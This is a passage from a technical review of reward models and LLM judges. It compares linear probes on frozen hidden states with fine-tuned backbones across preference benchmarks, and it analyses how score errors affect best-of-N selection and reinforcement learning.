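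Choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on LLMBar, so the researchers regressed length and eight other surface features out of the probes' inputs. The larger probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. The lens probe fell to 61.0%. On a subset with balanced lengths, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict scored 48.2%. The hidden states therefore contain information about the better answer that the verdict doesn't reflect, but much less than one would infer from the headline figure.

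The first column of results is the study's "surface-confound score", the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths. Across the eight benchmarks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the verdict. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. The study suggests training a probe if the score is above roughly 0.75, and otherwise averaging the verdict over both orders.

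Part of this correlation is almost guaranteed, because a probe trained on a benchmark's own labels can learn whatever length rule holds there, and that rule helps more where length predicts the labels well. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predicted the label 98% of the time. With those features removed, the probe did only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels.

The length classifier beats both probes on RewardBench 2, and on LLMBar it beats the lens probe but not the larger one. It would be a poor reward model, since it is near chance on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length is only weakly related to the label. A probe that has learned to rely on length will have the same weakness.

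Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, and HH-RLHF, which contains human choices of helpful and harmless answers, are closer to everyday preference. The larger probe reached 63.1% on Chatbot Arena and 55.5% on HH-RLHF. Averaging the verdict over both orders, which needs no labels, gave 61.6% and 58.2%. The MT-Bench result looks better because 75.6% is close to the rough ceiling of 77% calculated above.

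The probes also needed labels from the benchmark they were scoring. A probe trained on LLMBar failed on RewardBench 2. Probes trained on several datasets together improved on the verdict for a dataset left out of training, but only by about 3 points.

The researchers found a direction in each judge's hidden states that encodes length. Removing it eliminated the bias towards longer answers but did not change agreement with the human labels, so length bias alone does not explain the verdict's errors.

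### Probes and fine-tuning on the same labels

*Opening LLM Judges* also compared the lens probe with fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned every weight of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,349 human labels from four benchmarks and tested it on 590 other pairs. In another, they trained low-rank adapters on 256 labels for each of four judges on three benchmarks. In both experiments, the probe was trained on the same labels as the fine-tuned model.

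| Test | Original verdict | Lens probe | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24B judge, all weights trained | 70.0 | 75.3 | 65.9 |
| The same without the safety pairs | 69.0 | 78.1 | 71.5 |
| Four judges with adapters, average | 55.0 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| LLMBar only | 43.7 | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| JudgeBench only | 54.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF only | 66.7 | 59.2 | 75.3 |

The two experiments had opposite results, and the one with adapters is more informative. The full fine-tuning used default settings and mainly taught the model to write its verdict in the expected format. The model's accuracy on the safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Adapters trained on a small fraction of the labels raised accuracy on the same benchmark, though with different judges, so the drop is more likely due to the training recipe than to fine-tuning itself.

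The researchers don't claim that a probe beats a well-tuned fine-tuned model. They didn't keep the fine-tuned model's individual predictions, so they could not test whether the probe's 9.4-point deficit was due to chance. The probe's lead over the original verdict did pass such a test. They used the weaker of their two probes throughout, which has only 41 trained parameters for the Mistral model. The larger probe might have narrowed the gap.

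### Scoring one answer at a time

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a reward head in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They prompted a model to rate a single answer and trained a probe on the hidden state at the position where the rating would begin. The rating prompt is the appended question from the discussion of layers and tokens, applied to general quality. They labeled the preferred answer in each pair "good" and the rejected one "bad".

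For comparison, the researchers used three scores from the model's output: a written rating from 1 to 10, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, and the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. They broke ties between written ratings at random. The table gives pairwise accuracy averaged over ten benchmarks.

| Model | Written rating | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
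|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The probe only matched the best output score for Phi-4 and Qwen3, but it had the advantage of working for all three models. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, often did not produce the requested "yes" or number, but its hidden states still contained a signal the probe could use. The results for individual benchmarks are harder to interpret. For instance, Phi-4's accuracy on JudgeBench is 59% with a 10-point scale and 81% with a 5-point scale, and the probes' results follow the same pattern as the 5-point scale. Some figures may therefore be listed under the wrong benchmark, which would not affect the averages.

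Few of these results strictly concern human preference. The probes in the table learned from pairs that GPT-4 annotated. Another set learned from stronger models' answers, labelled good, and weaker models' answers, labelled bad. The average accuracies of the two sets were within a point of each other. Girrbach and colleagues also considered votes from users of a public chatbot arena, but found the signal too weak to be useful. That fits the low accuracies on Chatbot Arena in the table of eight benchmarks.

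The researchers also had 22 language models answer 1,000 prompts and compared each score's ranking with GPT-5 mini's. Probes trained on GPT-4-annotated data had a rank correlation of 0.43 for Phi-4 and 0.46 for Qwen3, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for the two models' written ratings. Probes trained on strong and weak models' answers did worse here than the written ratings, at 0.33 and 0.37. The GPT-4-annotated data came from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably helped the probes trained on it.

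Probes did less well at reproducing ratings on a fixed scale. Over seven sets of human and GPT-4 ratings, the average correlation was 0.46 for Phi-4's probe and 0.59 for the ratings Phi-4 wrote itself. The researchers suggest that the logistic loss pushes the probe's scores towards the extremes. The training data may also explain the result, because each prompt contributed one good and one bad answer, so training did little to make the probe's scores comparable across prompts.

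### Expert ratings of summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. The labels come from three human experts, who rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers prompted Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, to rate one summary on one criterion at a time. They then read the hidden state at the prompt's last token in layer 53, out of 62 layers in Gemma and 64 in Qwen.

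Their probe is an ordinal regression, which computes one linear score and learns four cut-offs that divide the score into the five ratings. They trained it on 1,280 summaries and tested it on 320. The table gives Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement with the experts' median rating. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3's rating | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5's rating | Qwen 3.5 probe |
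|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The probe beat the model's own rating in seven of eight cases, but the huge gap on fluency may overstate the probe's advantage. The rubric included a penalty for capitalisation errors, and all the summaries are in lower case. If a model gives 2 to most summaries that experts rate 5, α can be negative even when the model ranks the summaries sensibly, because α also penalises a constant offset. Such an offset wouldn't matter in a reward model. To address this, Haldar and colleagues also fitted a probe to the model's rating. This improved agreement, but it remained lower than for probes on the model's internal features.

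Probes on fewer than 90 features from a sparse autoencoder gave similar results to probes on the full hidden state, which has more than 5,000 entries. For Qwen 3.5 on consistency, α rose from 0.62 to 0.69 with the sparse features. The full-state probe may have overfitted, since it had only 1,280 training summaries.

The split allowed summaries of the same article or from the same system to appear in both the training and test data. Many correctness probes recognise easy questions, but these probes are unlikely to have only recognised easy articles, because the article explains almost none of the variance in the experts' ratings. The system that wrote the summary explains up to 31%, so recognising a system's style could have helped. Simple statistics of the text predicted the fluency ratings poorly, with an α of 0.14 at best, but this does not rule out an effect of style, because a hidden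 state contains far more information about it. The systems also predate current language models, so a head that has learned to spot their errors may find few of them in modern summaries.

*Opening LLM Judges* seems to contradict both studies. It tested single-answer scoring on two sets of human ratings in Indian languages and found no gain from reading hidden states. Its explanation is that with only one answer, differences in length or position can't bias the verdict, so a probe has no such bias to correct.

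But the numbers hardly support any conclusion about single-answer heads. On one set, the average correlation with human ratings was −0.006 for the models' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On the other, it was 0.013 and −0.053. Because both methods failed, the test can't show that the output already contained the useful information in the hidden states. Each set had only 80 rated answers, which is too few to train most probes well and gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.11. The researchers limit their claim to errors that arise from surface features, and accept that a badly calibrated output can be another reason to read hidden states.

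The results for existing scalar reward models also suggest that the usual readout misses some information about human preferences. Rewards read from a middle layer had a rank correlation of up to 0.36 with the human labels, compared with 0.06 for the reward model's own head. The 0.36 is for the best layer, whereas the head always reads the same one, so the true difference may be smaller.

### Several heads and a gate

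One could split a preference into named parts, like SummEval's four criteria, and give each part its own linear head. The best-known reward model of this kind is ArmoRM (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has 19 regression heads on a frozen backbone. The heads were trained on eight datasets with separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. Each dataset rates only some of the attributes, so missing ratings are left out of the loss. Wang and colleagues kept similar attributes from different datasets separate because human annotators had rated some and GPT-4 others, under different rules.

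Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity.

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The result is still a linear head, with weights wᵢ − λᵢw_verbosity. Like other fixed corrections for length, this one is the same for every prompt.

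The gate then turns the 19 corrected scores into one reward. It is a neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its input is the hidden state p(x) at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. A softmax at the end makes its 19 outputs gᵢ positive and makes them add up to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(p(x))·rᵢ′(x, y).

Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else frozen.

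For any one prompt the weights gᵢ are constants, so the reward is a linear function of the answer's hidden state. Across prompts it isn't linear, because it multiplies weights that depend on the prompt by scores that depend on the answer. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, and answer B scores 0.2 and 0.9. For a request about explosives, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, so A gets 0.34 and B gets 0.76. For a request about algebra, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1. Two answers with the same attribute scores as A and B would then get 0.83 and 0.27, reversing the order, which couldn't happen if the weights were fixed.

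ArmoRM therefore has no single reward direction, as Nadaf notes. The reward-lens toolkit approximates one by averaging the 19 heads' directions, which ignores the gate.

The gate is less flexible than a general nonlinear head. Its weights are never negative, so it can reduce how much an attribute counts but can't count it against an answer. An answer that beats another on all 19 corrected scores therefore gets the higher reward for every prompt. In the earlier example of users who want a list only when they ask for one, the gate would need a head that rewards plain prose as well as one that detects lists.

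On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its backbone. It scored higher on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 vs. 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 vs. 86.4), but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 vs. 99.4). The researchers didn't test the heads with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed. Some of the improvement may come from new training data, such as the gate's 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical solutions, which could have helped with reasoning.

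That backbone was already a reward model, and Wang and colleagues did not try the same heads on a Llama-3 model without preference training.

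## When is it worth training the backbone too?

A linear probe can only weight features that the frozen backbone already computes, while training the backbone can add new ones. For example, if users want a list only when they ask for one, a linear head needs a feature that multiplies "the user asked for a list" by "the answer is a list". A feed-forward layer can learn to compute that product if the backbone is trained. But training also changes features that were already useful, which can make the reward model worse on answers unlike its training data.

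A single gradient step shows where the two effects come from. Razin and colleagues' formula for how a step on one training pair changes another answer's reward has a single term, because it assumes a frozen backbone. If the backbone's weights move too, there is a second term:

Δr = η · p · [h̄·(h⁺ − h⁻) + (J̄ᵀw)·(J⁺ᵀw − J⁻ᵀw)]

Here η is the step size, p is the probability that the head gives to the wrong order, h̄ is the other answer's hidden state, and each J holds the derivatives of one answer's hidden state with respect to the backbone's weights. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) derives the same split for classifiers, as an approximation for small changes. The second term appears only in fine-tuning and depends on w. The standard recipe starts from a random w, so the first steps push the hidden states of preferred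 answers along a direction unrelated to quality.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out the consequences for a linear network. It turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns these into the prediction v·Bx. The argument assumes that pretraining produced good features and that the training inputs cover only some directions of the input space. It then runs as follows:

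1. The head starts at random values, so its predictions are poor and the errors are large.
2. The gradient for B is a sum over the training inputs, and each term is proportional to that input's error and to v. Large errors therefore send large gradients into the features.
3. These gradients change Bx for inputs that resemble the training data. For an input at right angles to all training inputs, Bx stays exactly as it was.
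4. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

Suppose the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂) and pretraining has found the feature x₁ + x₂. The only training input is (1, 0), with output 2. A linear probe learns the weight v = 2 on this feature and correctly predicts 2 for the new input (0, 1).

Now we start from v = 0 and train the feature's weights b₁ and b₂, both initially 1, along with the head. With very small steps, v and b₁ grow together, keeping b₁² − v² at 1, until v·b₁ = 2, when v is about 1.25 and b₁ about 1.60. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was zero in training, so the prediction for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2, even though both methods fit the training data perfectly.

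For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fine-tuned network's error under distribution shift. The bound depends on how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. They also prove that if the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than a probe on data like the training data, because it can correct the features.

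Their experiments on image classification fit both predictions. The table gives average accuracies over six datasets and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Like the training data | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets with distribution shift. The other two were built to closely resemble the training data. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning could also do better under distribution shift.

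The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the outcome. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than in the theory, where some features move and others don't move at all.

### Fitting the head first

The remedy, shown in the table's last row, is to train a linear probe first and then use its weights as the starting head for fine-tuning. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the head starts at v = 2, where the training error is already zero, so the features never change. In the image experiments, this order moved the features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Fitting the probe adds little compute.

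Tomihari and Sato add a reason based on the length of w. Doubling that length makes a gradient step move the hidden states twice as far but change the score four times as much. The same correction to the scores therefore needs only half the change to the features. Probes tend to have long weight vectors because the logistic loss keeps falling as the scores spread out. By the same reasoning, a probe fitted with a strong penalty has a short w and probably protects the features less. A long w also makes the predicted probabilities too extreme, but dividing all scores by a constant corrects this without changing any ranking.

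Fitting the probe before training the backbone also works with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter contributes nothing at first, so the network starts with exactly the hidden states used to fit the probe. Adapters alone don't protect the pretrained features, though. Tomihari and Sato show that, in the linear setting, training with LoRA approximates full fine-tuning.

### The same test on preference data

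*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model that has a frozen backbone with one that has rank-32 adapters. Both used Gemma-2B-it, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, and were trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. The shifted test sets were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the human judgments of MT-Bench. The third method in the table is the paper's own.

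| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | LoRA with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | LoRA | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | LoRA with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
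| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | LoRA with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the 8,000-pair result as a sign of feature distortion, but freezing helped on only one of the two shifted sets. That set, HHH-Alignment, has 221 comparisons, so the 3.7-point gap is about eight comparisons and could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues also note that fine-tuning's disadvantage disappears with enough data, and by 40,000 pairs LoRA was ahead everywhere.

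With fifty times as many labels, the frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose by only 1.6 points, while LoRA's rose by 6.0. More labels help to estimate the best weights for the existing features, but 8,000 pairs were evidently nearly enough for that. The frozen model was limited by its hidden states, or at least by the last one in this small backbone.

Two details complicate this reading. The paper describes the frozen model's head as nonlinear in one place and implies in another that it was linear. If it was nonlinear, the head is even less likely to be the cause of the limit. The researchers also seem to have trained every model with the same small learning rate and two passes through the data, instead of training the frozen model's head until its loss reached a minimum. A better fit might have raised the 62.2%, although training for fifty times as many steps barely raised it.

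Their own method avoids both frozen features and distorted ones. It keeps the language model's output matrix alongside the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states. The total loss is (1 − α) times the Bradley-Terry loss plus α times a text-generation loss, which in its simplest version falls as the model assigns higher probability to the preferred answers. With α at only 0.01, this method beat both alternatives on all three test sets at every data size. On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs improved from 68.2% to 78.3% with a linear head and to 78.4% with a nonlinear one, so a more flexible head added almost nothing once the backbone could adapt.

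*GRAM* (2025) reports mixed results from freezing part of the network, a milder intervention than a linear probe. In an 8-billion-parameter reward model, this raised the RewardBench score by 2.6 points and lowered accuracy on data like the training data by 1.4 points. Freezing the embedding layer of a 3-billion-parameter model brought no comparable gain on RewardBench. Kumar and colleagues predict the direction of the trade-off seen in the larger model, but its absence in the smaller one suggests that it depends on which weights one freezes.

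Freezing the backbone can also be useful after it has been fine-tuned. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the head of an existing reward model during reinforcement learning, because retraining the whole model would take too much compute. It cites work on image and text classifiers showing that refitting the last layer on a small dataset made networks more robust. For a reward model that has learned to prefer long answers, this suggests refitting w on pairs of equally long answers before collecting enough such pairs to retrain the backbone.

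### Small networks on stored hidden states

A nonlinear head on a frozen backbone is a middle option between a linear probe and LoRA. It can combine features that the backbone represents separately, such as request and format, and it can still be trained on stored vectors.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for such heads in *Reusing Embeddings*. They stored one vector of 2,048 numbers from Gemma-2B for each answer, then trained either a neural network with under 600,000 weights or gradient-boosted decision trees on these vectors. They compared the results with those of fine-tuned models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B with rank-8 adapters. An existing reward model supplied the labels for prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers added noise so that between 5% and 45% of the labels were wrong. They used 500 to 10,000 pairs.

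The small heads always beat the fine-tuned GPT-2. They did as well as the fine-tuned Gemma-2B on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness, where Gemma gained more from additional and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, the small heads did as well or better, as would be expected if a flexible backbone fits the noise along with the signal. No linear head was tested, so we don't know whether one would have done as well. The labels may also have been unusually easy for a head to reproduce, because they came from another language model rather than from people.

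Freezing the backbone saves a lot of computation. On 10,000 samples, the trees trained in 8 seconds and the neural network in 28 seconds on CPUs, while Gemma-2B with adapters took 79 minutes on a GPU. Sun and colleagues point out that the vectors are a by-product of writing the answer, but this is true only if the frozen backbone wrote it. Scoring another model's answers requires running the backbone over them first, and adapters always require this extra pass because they change the hidden states.

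### Transformer probes on frozen states

A larger head can read every token instead of one. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with fewer than 10 million weights to detect wrong steps in a model's reasoning. It reads the frozen model's hidden states from all layers at each token, combines information across the reasoning's tokens, and averages the result over each step. They trained it on 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either a larger model or the frozen model itself labelled the steps, with access to the correct answer.

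The comparison was with process reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge individual steps. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps. On steps written by Qwen3-8B, random scoring gets 0.13 on mathematics and 0.37 on other tasks.

| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model, 7 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.595 |
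| Transformer probe, self-labelled | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The pattern resembles the one in the image experiments, with the fine-tuned model slightly ahead on familiar data and the frozen one ahead under distribution shift. Feature distortion could explain this, but so could other differences between the models. The fine-tuned models were trained on other models' solutions with different labels, and their input is only the text, while the probe uses the internal states of the model that wrote the steps. Averaging the two kinds of score with learned weights beat either alone on all three mathematics datasets, so the two methods probably detect different errors.

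The result also depends on the model. For Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before answering, the best fine-tuned scorer beat the probe on mathematics, 0.748 to 0.631, and the probe led only narrowly elsewhere, 0.558 to 0.532.

A linear probe did worse than the transformer in the same study, partly because it was trained to label every token of a wrong step as wrong. A transformer trained on those token labels also did worse than the one trained on whole steps. A linear head on the average state of each step would have been a fairer test.

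### When bigger heads stop helping

Six, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAGCompass*, tried about twenty head designs on one ranking task. Five search systems each return a set of passages for a question, and the scorer chooses the set from which a language model will write the best answer. Answers are measured by F1, their overlap with the correct answer. Always using the best single search system gives 0.278, and choosing perfectly every time would give 0.751.

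The researchers first fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model for this task, using a linear readout of the token "yes" as the score, and reached 0.341. They then froze that model and trained a two-layer transformer on its hidden states to compare the five candidates with each other, which raised the result to 0.355. Changing the head's depth, pooling, loss or dropout gave at most about 0.353. Training the head and backbone together gave 0.360 to 0.362.

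The last gain is too small to matter. Results for the same design vary by 0.003 to 0.006 between random seeds, and the best of several runs looks better than it is. When Six and colleagues ran two jointly trained versions with three seeds each, the versions averaged 0.352 and 0.356, no better than the frozen one. Even a real gain of 0.007 would shrink to about 0.001 over all questions, because the reported scores leave out the 81% of questions on which the choice of search system makes little or no difference. Changing the training labels from passage relevance to final-answer quality helped more than joint training, raising the score by 0.021.

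Fine-tuning still mattered, because the "frozen" backbone had already been fine-tuned for exactly this task, and that fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over a single search system. In an earlier trial, the researchers put all five sets of passages into one prompt and trained a linear head on the last hidden state. That model scored 0.274 with the backbone frozen and 0.286 with it trained, a larger gap, though neither result was good.

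Six and colleagues froze a jointly trained backbone and fitted a new head to it. The new head reached 0.360, matching joint training, so the small advantage of joint training, if it was real, came from the hidden states and not from how the head was trained. Anyone who fine-tunes a reward model can run this check in minutes.

### The comparisons side by side

The table collects the comparisons between frozen and trained backbones from this and earlier sections. In each pair of scores, the winner's comes first.

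| Study | Property | Labels | Test data | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Preference | 8,000 pairs | Like training | LoRA, 66.1 to 62.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Preference | 8,000 pairs | Two shifted sets | Frozen on one, 68.8 to 65.1; level on the other |
| Yang and colleagues | Preference | 400,000 pairs | All three sets | LoRA, by 1.7 to 8.3 points |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | Harmlessness | 500–10,000 pairs | Like training | Level |
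| Sun and colleagues (2025) | Helpfulness | 500–10,000 pairs | Like training | LoRA, unless labels are few or noisy |
| Maiya and colleagues | Ratings and common sense | 5,000 | Like training | Probe, against one pass of fine-tuning |
| *Opening LLM Judges* | Preference | 256 per benchmark | Like training | LoRA, 72.4 to 63.4 |
| *Opening LLM Judges* | Preference | 3,349 | Like training | Probe, 75.3 to 65.9, against default fine-tuning |
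| Pitis and colleagues | Format | Under 1,000 per rule | Like training | Fine-tuned, 94.6–95.8 to 83.5 |
| Pitis and colleagues | Contract terms | 423 per statement | Like training | Fine-tuned, 84.1–84.6 to 47.6 |
| Pitis and colleagues | Harmlessness | 10,000 | Like training | Fine-tuned, by about 2 points |
| Pitis and colleagues | Steps in mathematics | 11,144 | Like training | Fine-tuned, 80.3–82.1 to 76.7 |
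| Guo and colleagues | Correct solutions (MATH) | 48,000 | Like training | Frozen, 57.5 to 51.1, against LoRA on another backbone |
| Chételat and colleagues | Multiple choice | Varies | Like training | LoRA on all six benchmarks |
| Ni and colleagues | Reasoning steps | 32,000 solutions | Like training | Fine-tuned, 0.514 to 0.498 |
| Ni and colleagues | Reasoning steps | 32,000 solutions | Shifted | Frozen, 0.667 to 0.595 |
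| Six and colleagues | Usefulness of passages | About 5,000 questions | Like training | Level, once the backbone is tuned |

Training the backbone usually works better than freezing it when the test data resemble the training data. In the comparisons where the frozen backbone did better, the fine-tuning was brief, used default settings or had very low rank. The margin varies widely between properties, as the four rows for Pitis and colleagues show. There are too few clean comparisons under distribution shift to say which approach works better there.

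### What to try, and what each result implies

These tests are ordered from least to most demanding. They need validation prompts similar to the training data and, if possible, a second set that differs from it in the way real use will. They also need enough pairs to detect small differences. If two heads disagree on 10% of 2,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that one head is better.

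1. **Fit a linear head, using a quarter, half and all of the labels.** If validation accuracy is still rising, more labels are probably the best investment. If it has levelled off, as in the frozen rows of Yang and colleagues, the limit lies in the features, the head's form or the noise in the labels. If the head does worse than the model's own "Yes" or "No", the fit is at fault, because that readout is linear too.
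2. **Train a head with one hidden layer on the same vectors.** A clear gain means that the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The backbone can stay frozen. No gain means either that the information is missing there or that the labels are too few to find it.
3. **Try another layer, the average over the answer's tokens, or an appended question.** If a linear head improves with a different layer or an average, the backbone had the information and the first head was reading the wrong place. If only the question helps, the backbone was able to make the judgment but didn't do so unprompted.
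4. **Train adapters, starting from the best linear head so far.** An improvement on both test sets suggests that the backbone had to learn a feature it lacked, and the extra cost is justified. An improvement only on data like the training data points to features specific to that dataset. It is then worth adding a text-generation loss or more varied labels before giving up on the frozen head. If adapters don't help at all, the likely limit is the labels, and the next thing to measure is how often two annotators agree.

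## Does a probe that ranks answers well also work for selection and training?

Most of the comparisons so far measured how often a score puts two given answers in the right order, and the score has no influence on which answers are in the test. In best-of-N selection, the score picks the answer, so its errors matter most among the answers it rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the score also changes the model that writes the answers, so after some training the head has to score answers unlike any that existed when the developers fitted it.

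Selection and training also differ in how far they can move a model from its usual behaviour. Choosing the best of 16 samples makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so an answer that the model writes once in a million attempts stays rare. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developers add one, so it can turn that rare answer into the model's standard reply.

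### From pairwise accuracy to better answers

An idealised case shows how pairwise accuracy relates to the gain from selection. Suppose that for every prompt, the score and the true quality of the model's answers are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and rescale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For ρ = 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, so the accuracy is 2/3. An answer with score s has an expected quality of ρs. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers therefore improves quality by ρ·M_N on average, where M_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. For 16 answers M_N is 1.77, so with ρ = 0.5 the chosen answer is on average about 0.88 standard deviations better than a random one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proves a version of this result for linear rewards on normally distributed features.

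| Correlation ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58.0% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 77.0% | 0.77 | 1.32 | 2.12 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.83 |

An accuracy of only 66.7% still captures half the gain from perfect selection. Improving the scores also usually takes less compute than drawing more samples. At ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, raising the accuracy to 77.0% adds 0.44 to the gain. Increasing N to 256 adds 0.53, but takes 16 times as much generation.

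The correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-rated answer captured 21.0% of the possible gain. In the normal model, the share captured equals the correlation, so the within-prompt correlation gives a prediction of 27%, much closer to the result than the 47% from the overall correlation. Ties probably explain some of the gap between 27% and 21%, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and rated both answers the same in 67% of comparisons. A linear head has an advantage here because its scores almost never tie.

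A probe's measured accuracy can also depend on which models wrote the answers in the test pairs. Public benchmarks often pair answers from different models, which can differ more obviously than two answers from the same model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a reward model's error as how often it misorders pairs of typical answers from the model that will generate the N samples.

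### Why the highest score can be misleading

In the normal model, more samples always help, if only slowly. Real scores can have errors that the normal model leaves out. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers have a flaw that puts their score above every ordinary answer's, and that their quality is 2 standard deviations below average. All other answers follow the normal model with ρ = 0.5. The flaw affects so few pairs that pairwise accuracy falls only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but it ruins selection from many samples:

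| Samples | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Gain without the flaw | Gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.17 | −0.33 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.41 | −1.74 |

Reinforcement learning on this score would eventually produce flawed answers almost every time, because they earn the most reward.

Linear scores are open to such errors because any movement along w raises them, whatever causes it. If an answer's hidden state changes by Δh, its score changes by w·Δh. A valid proof and a confident closing sentence therefore raise the score equally if they move the hidden state equally far along w. The score also never levels off. If a little more detail raises it by 1, a shift ten times as large in the same direction raises it by 10, even if the answer has become unreadable. The weight vector is a weighted average of differences between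 training answers, so it carries no information about what such extreme hidden states mean.

Yu and colleagues distinguish the directions that affect true quality from those that affect only the score. When the correlation ρ between score and true quality is 0.5, the directions that affect only the score account for three quarters of its variance. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then on average 0.88 standard deviations better than a random answer, but its score error is also 1.53 standard deviations higher. Selection therefore favours answers that the score overrates, even when quality and error are normally distributed.

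Their experiments show the decline that the normal model rules out. They sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used an existing reward model, not a linear probe, to choose among them. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

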